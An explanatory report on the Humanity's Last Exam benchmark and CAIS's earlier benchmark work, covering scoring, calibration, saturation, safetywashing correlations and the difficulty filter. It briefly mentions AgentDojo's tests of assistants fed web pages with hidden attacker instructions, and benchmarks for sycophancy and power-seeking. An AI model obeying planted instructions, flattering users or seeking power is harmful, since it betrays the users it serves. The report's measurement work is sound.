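# Humanity's Last Exam and the shift from steering researchers to informing policymakers

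## What benchmarks are and what Humanity's Last Exam set out to do

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. It has 2,500 academic questions for testing large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI published it in January 2025. Subject experts wrote the questions, and the organisers kept only those that leading models of the time failed.

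Dan Hendrycks, the co-founder and director of CAIS, had earlier argued that people worried about the dangers of AI should build benchmarks to influence what machine-learning researchers work on. "Humanity's Last Exam" describes a different use, in which scores give scientists and policymakers a reference point. Whether the audience has really changed depends partly on how benchmarks work and partly on who reads them.

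### How a benchmark produces a score

Here is an invented question. A solid has 20 triangular faces, and every edge joins two faces. How many edges does it have? The triangles have 60 sides in total, and each edge accounts for two of them, so the answer is 30. A collection of 200 questions like this, each with its answer, is called a test set to distinguish it from training data, the material a model learned from. A model that gets 50 of the 200 right has an accuracy of 25%.

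In the exact-match format, the model has to produce the answer itself, and a grader compares it with the answer key. If the key says "30", the grader should also accept "thirty" and "30 edges", which a program that compares character by character would reject. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) used another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the grader in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*. The grader had to allow for equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction.

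In the multiple-choice format, the model picks from a list, here perhaps 12, 20, 30, 60 and 90. (A careful question writer includes 60 because a model that skips the halving step would get that answer.) Grading is trivial, but a blind guess among five options is right one time in five. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, so a model that guessed on all of those and left the rest blank would score, on average, just under 5% at most. Both formats need closed-ended questions, which have one short answer that a program can check, so HLE bans open-ended questions and any that depend on subjective interpretation.

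Luck enters in another way too, because any test set is only a sample of the questions someone might have asked. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

At 25% accuracy, the margin of error is roughly 6 percentage points either way on a 200-question test and 1.7 points on a 2,500-question test. HLE's makers report margins of this size with their accuracy figures, so on those margins alone, a one-point lead on HLE means very little.

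Beside accuracy, HLE's makers report a second number, which concerns calibration: whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model attaches 50% confidence, half should be right. The HLE team asks each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and computes a root-mean-square calibration error. The usual calculation sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, then compares average confidence with accuracy inside each group $g$:

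$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,(\text{confidence}_g - \text{accuracy}_g)^2}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of answers in the group and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 50 with 50% confidence, and gets 5 of the first group right and 25 of the second. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 80 points and zero, so the error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8^2}$, or about 57%. A plain average of the two gaps would be only 40%, because squaring gives gross overconfidence more weight.

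Accuracy and calibration error each leave something out. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that HLE, like most benchmarks, gives no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's accuracy score. The paper also treats calibration error as at best a loose guide to hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, because it measures only how well a model estimates its own chance of being right. For example, a model that answered every question wrongly and claimed 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

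### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer show which is better. If five models answer between 196 and 199 of 200 questions correctly, their order is mostly chance, and a much better sixth model could score only slightly higher. (The ceiling is below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong.) HLE was a response to this problem. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, until then a standard test of broad academic knowledge, and Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes saturated benchmarks as "losing their utility as a measurement tool".

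Contamination is the leaking of test questions into training data. Suppose somebody posts the question about the 20-faced solid on a forum, with the answer, and a company trains its next model on the forum's pages. That model may produce "30" from memory, which would raise its score even if it is no better at counting the edges of solids that weren't in its training data.

Benchmark makers can check whether a model has learned the test by publishing some questions and holding back others of the same kind. If the model does markedly better on the published ones, they have reason to suspect that it has. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a separate private set for this comparison. Its results also list models that came out after its release separately, because the builders of those models had access to the public questions.

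Publishing a benchmark's questions lets outsiders check them for mistakes and run the test without asking permission, but keeping them secret protects against leaks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of simple tasks, is much less public than HLE. The company published about a fifth of the 544 prompts.

### The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam

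The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022, has reasons to address both researchers and the wider public. Its mission, according to its *About us* page, is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI through research, advocacy and field-building (getting more people to work on AI safety and supporting those who do). The same page lists policymakers and business leaders among those CAIS wants to equip to manage AI risk. According to its *Research Projects* page, its own scientists aim to develop "foundational benchmarks and methods", and CAIS rules out research that makes a model safer by making it more capable in general. CAIS also campaigns, and in May 2023 it published a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed. In November 2026 it led a statement against Anthropic's conduct, with more than 1,000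 signatories according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, an edition of its newsletter for readers without a technical background.

Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale AI in 2016 to label data for other companies' AI systems. The company later began selling human feedback for training language models and evaluations of finished models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. In February 2025, shortly after HLE's release, it became an outside evaluator of models for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in June 2025 for more than $14 billion, and Wang left to work there. One of the exam's two makers therefore does business with developers whose models the exam tests and with a government that might want to know the results.

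The exam covers more than a hundred subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10%, physics 9%, and the humanities and social sciences 9%. The rest are in chemistry, engineering and a mixed category. About 14% of the questions require the model to read an image as well as text. Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries took part. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires the model to translate the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone. A third requires it to list the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms, based on recent research into how medieval readers pronounced Biblical Hebrew. The number of questions changed after the launch, so older descriptions differ. Scale AI's preview page gives 2,700, and UK Government BEIS's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page in a British government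 library of ready-to-run evaluations, gives 3,000.

The "last" in the title refers only to one kind of test. In the original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented HLE as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind" but added that it was "far from the last benchmark for AI". They thought that exams with short, checkable answers might soon stop being useful for testing models, and that other kinds of test would have to replace them. The *Nature* version drops the claim to finality and uses the initials after introducing the full name.

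Scale AI announced the exam as a test of whether AI systems had reached "world-class expert-level reasoning and knowledge capabilities". The *Nature* paper adds a public purpose for releasing the questions, "to inform research and policymaking". It describes HLE as "a common reference point for scientists and policymakers", which should allow better-informed discussion of where AI development is heading, its possible risks and the governance measures it needs.

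### Steering and informing

In this report, steering means using a benchmark to change which problems researchers work on, and informing means using one to tell people outside research how capable AI systems are.

A benchmark can steer researchers, inform policymakers, or do both. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions that each rest on a false assumption, such as one asking when a treaty came into force when no country ever signed it, and a model earns the point only by noticing the error. If doctoral students drop other projects to develop and publish methods for raising the score, the benchmark has steered research. If a health ministry looks at the scores before deciding whether a chatbot may answer patients' questions, the benchmark has also informed a policymaker. Either effect can occur alone, since students might compete over a score that no official ever hears of, or the ministry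 might rely on a test that researchers find too dull to work on. Plenty of benchmarks have neither effect because nobody runs them again after the first paper. The effect of the same 400 questions depends on who uses the scores and what they do next, so a maker's statement of purpose is evidence of intention but doesn't establish the benchmark's effect.

Statements of purpose are often mixed. Kelly and colleagues want evaluations that "measure and raise the reliability floor", so they are asking developers to improve reliability as well as measuring it. Their scoring shows room for improvement on simple tasks that might otherwise seem solved. The five best models solve 96% to 98% of these tasks on a single attempt, but average only 85.8% under a stricter rule that requires success across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task.

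Humanity's Last Exam leans towards informing, and mentions policymakers in both its abstract and its closing paragraph. But it also tries to steer people who build tests and models. It is meant to hasten a move towards benchmarks for more open-ended abilities, and it suggests that future models should improve in computational efficiency as well as accuracy on the exam.

### Who might be listening

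HLE has four possible audiences, and they want different things from a score. Academic researchers choosing what to work on get a measurable problem they can publish on. They may also study the benchmark itself. For example, the work on accuracy and hallucination uses HLE as an example of a benchmark that gives no credit when a model admits it doesn't know the answer.

Companies that train AI models can use a score as an internal target and as publicity. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that OpenAI and Google had featured HLE in reports on their language models by mid-2025. These developers make it hard to separate research from the outside world, because they employ many of the researchers a benchmark might steer and publish many of the scores that outsiders read.

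Governments may want to know what AI systems can do before they write rules for them, buy them or prepare for their misuse. The British software library that includes HLE lets an official evaluator run the exam without relying on a company's account of its own model. Officials and legislators can also hear about a benchmark through intermediaries. On 6 February 2025, about two weeks after the launch, the Center for AI Policy told readers in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that most college students would not even understand the questions, and reproduced a chemistry problem as an example.

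Forecasters who try to estimate how fast AI will advance and when it will reach particular abilities need measurements that stay comparable over time. Saturation is especially troublesome for them because once scores level off near a benchmark's maximum, they can't tell from those scores whether progress has continued. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, introduces HLE on its page about the exam as an answer to this problem.

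Hendrycks's earlier argument was about researchers, and the HLE paper adds policymakers as an audience. The first question is whether officials and forecasters now act on HLE scores while researchers take their direction from elsewhere, or whether only the description of the audience has changed. The second is what a safety organisation gains when its benchmark informs people outside research, and what it loses if the benchmark no longer steers anyone towards safer systems.

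## Steering research by choosing what gets measured

In 2022, Hendrycks set out the case for steering with Thomas Woodside, the first employee of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). They wrote a series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety, and Woodside helped draft CAIS's *Devising ML Metrics*, an essay of advice for people who want to build benchmarks. By then Hendrycks had led work on ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers, and on MMLU and MATH, two benchmarks for language models.

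### Why a metric might steer a field

Machine-learning theory offers little guidance about which change to a model will improve it, so researchers try many changes and keep the ones that raise a score. A shared score lets groups with unrelated methods compare results and makes small gains visible, so one group can build on another's. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says competition on leaderboards has been the main way the field advances. His main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Companies spent much of the 2010s competing to build models that could tell the dog breeds in it apart.

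Researchers also prefer problems on which they can show progress. A doctoral student who worries that a model might fail in unfamiliar conditions has no result to report until someone turns that worry into a test with a score. The student can then try a method, report an improvement and publish it. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that whoever defines a metric influences what the field works on, so people worried about AI should define metrics that track progress on the problems they care about.

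A benchmark can influence researchers without persuading them that AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is science fiction may still enjoy raising a robustness score. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the subject into four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual events), monitoring (detecting misuse and hidden faults), alignment (building models that pursue human values) and external safety (using machine learning against wider risks such as cyberattacks). It called for new benchmarks, such as ones that include extreme events that are hard even for people, and for tests that catch a model contradicting itself. Hendrycks later explained in a Pragmatic AI Safety post that he and his co-authors had written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (threats to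 humanity's survival).

A test is useful for steering research only if progress on it carries over to the real problem. Hendrycks and Woodside use "microcosm" for a simpler problem that resembles a hard one closely enough for this to happen. For example, a designer who wants a fast racing bicycle can start by reducing its drag in a wind tunnel, which leaves out hills and rain but still gives useful results. Few researchers cared about identifying spaniels, but a model that did better on ImageNet usually did better on other image datasets too. Hardt reports that the ranking of models held even on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. The ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two methods, but an official who wants to know how good a model is needs the accuracy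 figure.

Another reason Hendrycks and Woodside preferred building datasets to inventing methods was that datasets last longer. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, made most earlier methods in computer vision irrelevant, and the language model BERT later did the same to older methods for processing text. An algorithm invented in the late 2000s to make AI safer would probably have been useless by 2022, but a good dataset from those years could still have been in use.

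Even if researchers follow metrics, defining a metric may not influence them, because people often define metrics that nobody follows. The Center for AI Safety concedes this and gives two reasons. A benchmark needs many good qualities at once, and a serious flaw in any of them may keep researchers from adopting it. If it needed six qualities and had an independent 80% chance of each, its chance of having all six would be only 26%. Researchers also tend to pick benchmarks that others already use, which makes it hard for a new one to catch on. The evidence that benchmarks steer research comes largely from the few that caught on, and Hardt calls their success "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

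### Rules for a benchmark that researchers will use

Most of the advice in *Devising ML Metrics* is about avoiding neglect. A benchmark should be large enough for researchers to detect a 1% improvement reliably, which in practice means at least a few thousand test questions. The margin of error on a single accuracy of 50% is still about 1.8 percentage points with 3,000 questions, so the rule may look too lenient. But two models that answer the same questions usually get most of the same ones right, and only the questions on which they differ affect the comparison. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share $q$ of $n$ questions, and their accuracies differ by $d$, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

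$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{(q-d^2)/n}.$$

With $q = 5\%$, $d = 1\%$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this comes to 0.8 points, so a one-point gain is just detectable. It would not be detectable if the models differed on 20% of the questions.

According to the essay, a benchmark should have one headline number, even when it covers very different subjects, because researchers may not want to report eight separate ones. The number should have a clear floor and ceiling, such as random guessing and a perfect score, since people hesitate to work on a benchmark that may already be nearly solved. Scores should also stay comparable over time, so the designer should build a benchmark that never needs updating.

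Models should score low on a benchmark when it is released. If they already get 90%, researchers will assume that little is left to do, so the designer should remove the parts that models can already solve. But the problem mustn't look hopeless, so the paper that introduces the benchmark should include a simple baseline and a new method that beats it. The benchmark should also be easy for researchers to start using. The essay recommends clean code and good documentation, and warns against tests that combine language, vision and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does well), because few researchers know all three. It also advises against using people to grade answers, which costs money and, at universities, requires approval from an ethics board. The choice of software matters too, since some companies ban popular packages for security reasons.

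Only a small part of the advice concerns whether a higher score would mean anything. Varied material, such as mathematics problems handwritten by many people, is harder to exploit than millions of problems generated by one program. Designers should also monitor later research, because reviewers sometimes miss methods that exploit quirks of the test. According to the essay, researchers may eventually solve a benchmark without solving the problem behind it, and someone then has to build another.

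### ImageNet-C, MMLU and MATH

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to draw attention to ordinary damage to pictures. Robustness research had recently concentrated on worst-case changes that an attacker designs to fool a classifier. ImageNet-C instead applies 15 common kinds of corruption, such as random noise, to ImageNet's test pictures at five strengths each. An early version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), told researchers not to train on any of the 75 combinations, because the aim was to test classifiers on kinds of damage absent from their training data.

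The same paper defined two measures for each kind of corruption, both relative to AlexNet:

$$\text{CE} = \frac{\sum_s E_s}{\sum_s E_s^{\text{AlexNet}}} \qquad\qquad \text{relative CE} = \frac{\sum_s \left(E_s - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_s \left(E_s^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Here $E_s$ is the error rate at strength $s$ and $E_{\text{clean}}$ is the error rate on undamaged pictures. Suppose AlexNet gets 40% of clean pictures wrong and 80% of damaged ones, while a newer network gets 20% and 60% wrong. Damage adds 40 points to each network's error rate, so the newer network's relative corruption error is 100%, meaning it copes with damage no better than AlexNet. Its corruption error (CE) is nevertheless 75%, because it is better at recognising pictures overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich found nearly this pattern, with negligible change in relative robustness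 between AlexNet and ResNet, a much more accurate network from 2015.

Other researchers adopted the benchmark. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), for example, used ImageNet-C to evaluate a new training method, the kind of work the benchmark's makers hoped for. But the paper's two summary figures for ImageNet-C, average error and mean corruption error, don't subtract errors on clean pictures, so a network could improve on both simply by becoming more accurate.

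MMLU had a far larger effect, though not all of it was intended. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing and 34.5% for crowd workers with no special training. The estimate for experts was 89.8%, based on 95th-percentile scores in the original exams where these were available and educated guesses where they weren't.

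MMLU's stated aims in 2020 were to help researchers find important shortcomings in models and to give a clearer picture of what the best models could do, so it was partly meant to inform from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted to change research by testing what models had picked up from reading large amounts of text, with at most five example questions per subject, instead of training them on thousands of questions like those in the test. They also wanted more work on law and morality, where models scored close to chance, because they thought systems aligned with human values would need to do well there. When they tried to improve a smaller model, RoBERTa, at law by training it on about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases, its accuracy rose only from 32.8% to 36.1%.

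According to Hardt, benchmarks that combine many tasks have become the standard way to evaluate language models, and technology executives quote their MMLU scores to shareholders. By the time HLE came out, MMLU was saturated, with the leading models scoring above the estimate for experts. It is much less clear whether MMLU drew people to work on law and morality. If each of the 57 subjects counts equally, a gain of 20 points in professional law raises the average by only 0.35 points, and a developer could raise it more by making the whole model more capable. The rule in favour of one headline number probably helped MMLU to spread, but it hid the subjects that MMLU's makers most wanted people to work on.

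*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) asked researchers more directly to change course. The dataset has 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, each with a full worked solution. Language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues called for new algorithms, arguing that larger models alone wouldn't close the gap. If the trend between model size and accuracy continued, a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%, more than $10^{23}$ times as many as GPT-3 had.

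The MATH paper also followed the rule about demonstrating a method that helps. Extra training on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises let a model with 0.1 billion parameters match one 130 times larger. The paper also left a puzzle for others to work on, which was that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before giving the answer. Models of practical size now score well above 40% on MATH, and they routinely work through a problem in steps before answering. That is roughly what the paper had asked for, but companies already had commercial reasons to want better reasoning, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the benchmark. Mathematical skill is also a general capability, so successfully steering researchers towards it could be a capabilities externality, meaning general progress as a side effect of safety work.

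### Paying others to build benchmarks

CAIS also tried to get other people to build benchmarks. Its *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* offered up to $500,000 in total, with a deadline of August 2023, and required only a short write-up of an idea that could help reduce existential risks from AI. In March 2024 CAIS opened SafeBench, a competition for finished benchmarks, with $250,000 in prizes from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Entries had to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", so that the competition would encourage progress in safety without encouraging general advances. Submissions were still open when HLE appeared, so CAIS was promoting safety benchmarks while releasing a general test of academic ability.

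The Center for AI Safety's newsletter edition *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reported in April 2025 that the competition drew nearly 100 entries and that eight won prizes. The judges considered how clearly each entry assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easy it was to evaluate the results. One winner, AgentDojo, tests AI assistants that handle untrusted material, such as a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions. It has 97 tasks and more than 600 security tests. Researchers can add a new defence and see whether fewer attacks succeed, which makes AgentDojo well suited to steering research.

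Cybench, which also won a first prize, has 40 professional-level hacking exercises. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic had already used it to evaluate leading models. Its use is the best documented of any winner's, and the purpose was presumably to inform these users about how dangerous a model's hacking skills were. Three other winners also measure abilities that may be risky: exploiting known flaws in web applications, finding errors in laboratory protocols, and a model's awareness of its own situation. The number of entries suggests that prize money can attract benchmark builders, but it doesn't show whether other researchers went on to work on the problems.

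### Testing safety benchmarks for capability

CAIS then examined whether safety benchmarks were steering researchers towards safety at all. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, a group that worked mainly at CAIS and included Hendrycks, asked whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply by becoming more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean passing off general improvements as progress in safety.

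They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. They arranged the scores in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighted combination of columns along which the models differed most. If $w_j$ is the weight on benchmark $j$, a model's capabilities score is

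$$\text{capabilities score}_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,w_j.$$

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models across all 12 benchmarks. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for one of the strongest.

Next they compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation, which runs from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 90%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues reported an average correlation of 67.5% for the capability benchmarks, and they counted anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

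| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
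| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely followed general capability. Hendrycks had led the work on some of these benchmarks, including ETHICS and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find difficult. Scores on ImageNet-A had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. GPQA is the closest of these tests to HLE, and its makers had proposed it for research on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. When the correlation is strongly negative, capability still largely determines the score, but a developer can't appear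 safer just by building a bigger model.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU. Root-mean-square calibration error, which Humanity's Last Exam also reports, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score tracks accuracy more closely because it adds a second term to the squared calibration error, and this term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. But the second term is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ for the first model and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for the other, so the more accurate model gets the better (lower) Brier score.

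These correlations are imprecise. If the calculation used all 26 chat models, the usual approximation gives a 95% range of about 76% to 95% for QuALITY. For Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes with a correlation of 62.1%, the range would be about 31% to 81%, which includes values that Ren and colleagues would call low. The results also describe models from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues think some older robustness tests may once have measured something distinct, and they want developers to repeat the check as training methods change. A high correlation across models also doesn't rule out useful research on a single model. For example, improving a fixed model's calibration will produce a real gain in its Brier score.

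Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule such as "hold the model fixed" would survive once a benchmark became popular. They point to research on damaged images, where early work proposed metrics that controlled for general ability and later work moved away from them. They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities, that designers look for safety properties with a low correlation, and that developers claim an improvement in safety only when safety has improved more than capability has. They also say a benchmark serves both to set up an implicit competition among developers and to provide information about what models can do, "which can guide policy". CAIS researchers were therefore describing both steering and informing in 2024, before HLE.

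### What a higher score has to mean

For steering to work, researchers must be able to raise the score, and the score must rise only when they make progress on the intended problem. Most of the rules in *Devising ML Metrics* serve the first condition. Hendrycks and Woodside noticed that academics gather in areas where a good idea can improve results. In 2022 they thought this was truer of image classification than of language, where more of the progress came from larger models. A university group has little reason to work on a benchmark if only a larger computing budget can raise the score, and the companies with such budgets would have trained larger models even without the benchmark.

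The second condition is harder to check. A low correlation with capabilities rules out one wrong reason for a rising score, but as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't make a benchmark good. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only familiar risks, typically with fixed prompts. A model could do well on these and still fail in a way nobody had anticipated. They also found that 166 (79%) used simple pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for their severity levels.

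Yu and colleagues use figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, to show how a pass rate can mislead. On one benchmark, the model refused 80.6% of requests involving violence or extremism and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which makes violence look like the more urgent problem. But in a collection of real chatbot conversations, violence made up 0.79% of queries and sexual content 5.93%. They propose multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are, which gives about 1.5 unrefused requests per 1,000 queries for violence and 9 for sexual content. (The paper prints different results for these two categories, but they don't follow from its formula.) A team using this measure instead of the refusal rate would work on sexual content before violence. Neither measure accounts for severity, and a single useful answer to someone planning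 an attack could do more damage than thousands of explicit stories.

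## Building a test that models fail, and how long it lasted

CAIS had advised people who build benchmarks to remove questions that models could already solve. HLE's organisers turned this advice into a rule, the difficulty filter, which accepted a question only if leading models failed it. The filter is the main reason scores were so low in January 2025, but it had much less influence on how long they stayed low.

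### From the call for questions to the finished set

Hendrycks has said that he got the idea for the exam from a conversation with Elon Musk, who found existing tests such as MMLU too easy. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the organisers dropped a working title, something like "The Last Stand", before the launch for one that was less apocalyptic and better suited to an exam. CAIS and Scale AI published a worldwide call for questions in mid-September 2024.

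The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, twice as much as CAIS's SafeBench competition offered for safety benchmarks. Half went to the best 50 questions, at $5,000 each, and half to the next 500, at $500 each. Most accepted questions won nothing, but their writers could all become co-authors of the paper. Phan and colleagues ordered contributors by number of accepted questions, which gave academics a reason to write several.

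Contributors had to supply a question, a short answer, a detailed explanation, a subject, and their own name and institution. The question had to be original, or at least a non-trivial combination of published facts, and impossible to answer with a quick web search. Contributors could use their own unpublished research. The organisers ruled out questions about what is ethical and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. They usually wanted graduate-level material, but told reviewers they could accept a handful of riddles and film questions, and could accept an easier question if models got it wrong. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives an example of the trivia that got in: "Who was Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology?"

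Before contributors could submit a question, the organisers' software put it to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which were among the strongest models of late 2024. If the question had no image, two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, also tried it. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with the contributor's. An exact-match question had to defeat every model. For a multiple-choice question the organisers allowed one model to be right, because it might have guessed. (If four models guess at random among five options, at most one of them is right about 82% of the time, so a question on which the models had no idea would usually pass.)

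The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Some attempts were presumably second tries at the same question. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding more answer options.

Questions that models fail can still be bad questions, so people with graduate degrees reviewed them. Scale AI recruited these reviewers through Outlier, its platform for hiring experts. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, with a score from 0 to 5 and comments that the contributor could use to improve it. The organisers and the best reviewers then chose among the questions that had scored well. They had instructions to mark down artificially difficult questions, such as those with long calculations that were hard only because the models had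 no calculator. Reviews took three to five minutes on average. Reviewers did not have to check an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes, and some wrong answers got through.

According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, about 6,000 candidate questions remained before the organisers settled on a public set and a private one. Phan and colleagues launched the exam on 23 January 2025 with 3,000 public questions. Over the next ten weeks, the organisers invited the public to report mistakes and removed the questions correctly reported. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, checked these by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. They replaced the removed questions from a reserve. On 3 April 2025 they fixed the public set at 2,500 questions, less than 4% of the number of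 attempts. They later reopened the site and made a second private set from the thousands of further submissions they received.

The organisers gave mathematics the largest share of the questions, 41%, because they thought very hard mathematics problems would test reasoning that is useful in many subjects. A model that improves by 10 points in mathematics alone therefore gains about 4 points overall, while the same improvement in engineering, which has 4% of the questions, adds 0.4 points. A model's scores can differ a lot between subjects. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's o3-mini got 18.6% of the text-only mathematics questions right, compared with 5.2% in the humanities and social sciences.

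### Why the first scores had to be low

Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose contributors have written 1,000 exact-match questions, and on any one attempt a model has a 60% chance of getting each of 500 right and a 2% chance of getting each of the other 500 right. If it takes all 1,000 as a test, it should get 300 of the easier questions and 10 of the harder ones right, for a score of 31%.

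Now suppose the organisers let the model try every question once and throw out the ones it gets right. About 200 of the easier questions and 490 of the harder ones survive. The model hasn't changed, so on the shorter test it should get 60% of the 200 and 2% of the 490, which is about 130 out of 690, or 19%. If the organisers keep only the questions that the model fails three times in a row, the score drops to about 6%.

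| Failures required | Easier questions left | Harder questions left | Expected score on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 31% |
| One | 200 | 490 | 19% |
| Three | 32 | 471 | 6% |

In general, if the model has a chance $p_i$ of getting question $i$ right, and the organisers require $k$ independent failures, its expected score on the survivors is

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^k}{\sum_i (1-p_i)^k}.$$

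As $k$ grows, the score falls towards the model's success rate on the hardest questions in the pool, which is 2% here. The organisers could have started with much easier questions and still got a score close to zero if they filtered strictly enough and had enough questions to discard. A low score at release therefore depends at least as much on the filter as on the subject's difficulty.

HLE's filter was strict because several models each had to fail a question. The four models that tried every question later scored 2.7% (GPT-4o), 4.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 4.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 8.0% (o1) on the finished exam. All but o1 scored lower than would be expected from guessing on the multiple-choice questions and leaving the rest blank. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the low scores were "partially by design". They attributed the remaining correct answers to luck and the randomness in models'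 output, and warned that small changes near zero were not strong evidence of progress.

The filter also affects some models more than others. A second model could score 31% on the same 1,000 questions with strengths unrelated to the original model's, so that half of the 500 easier questions are hard for it and half of the 500 harder ones are easy. Removing the questions that the original model can do removes the second model's strong and weak questions at the same rate. The second model still scores 31% on what is left while the original scores 6%, a gap of 25 points between two models that did equally well on the full set.

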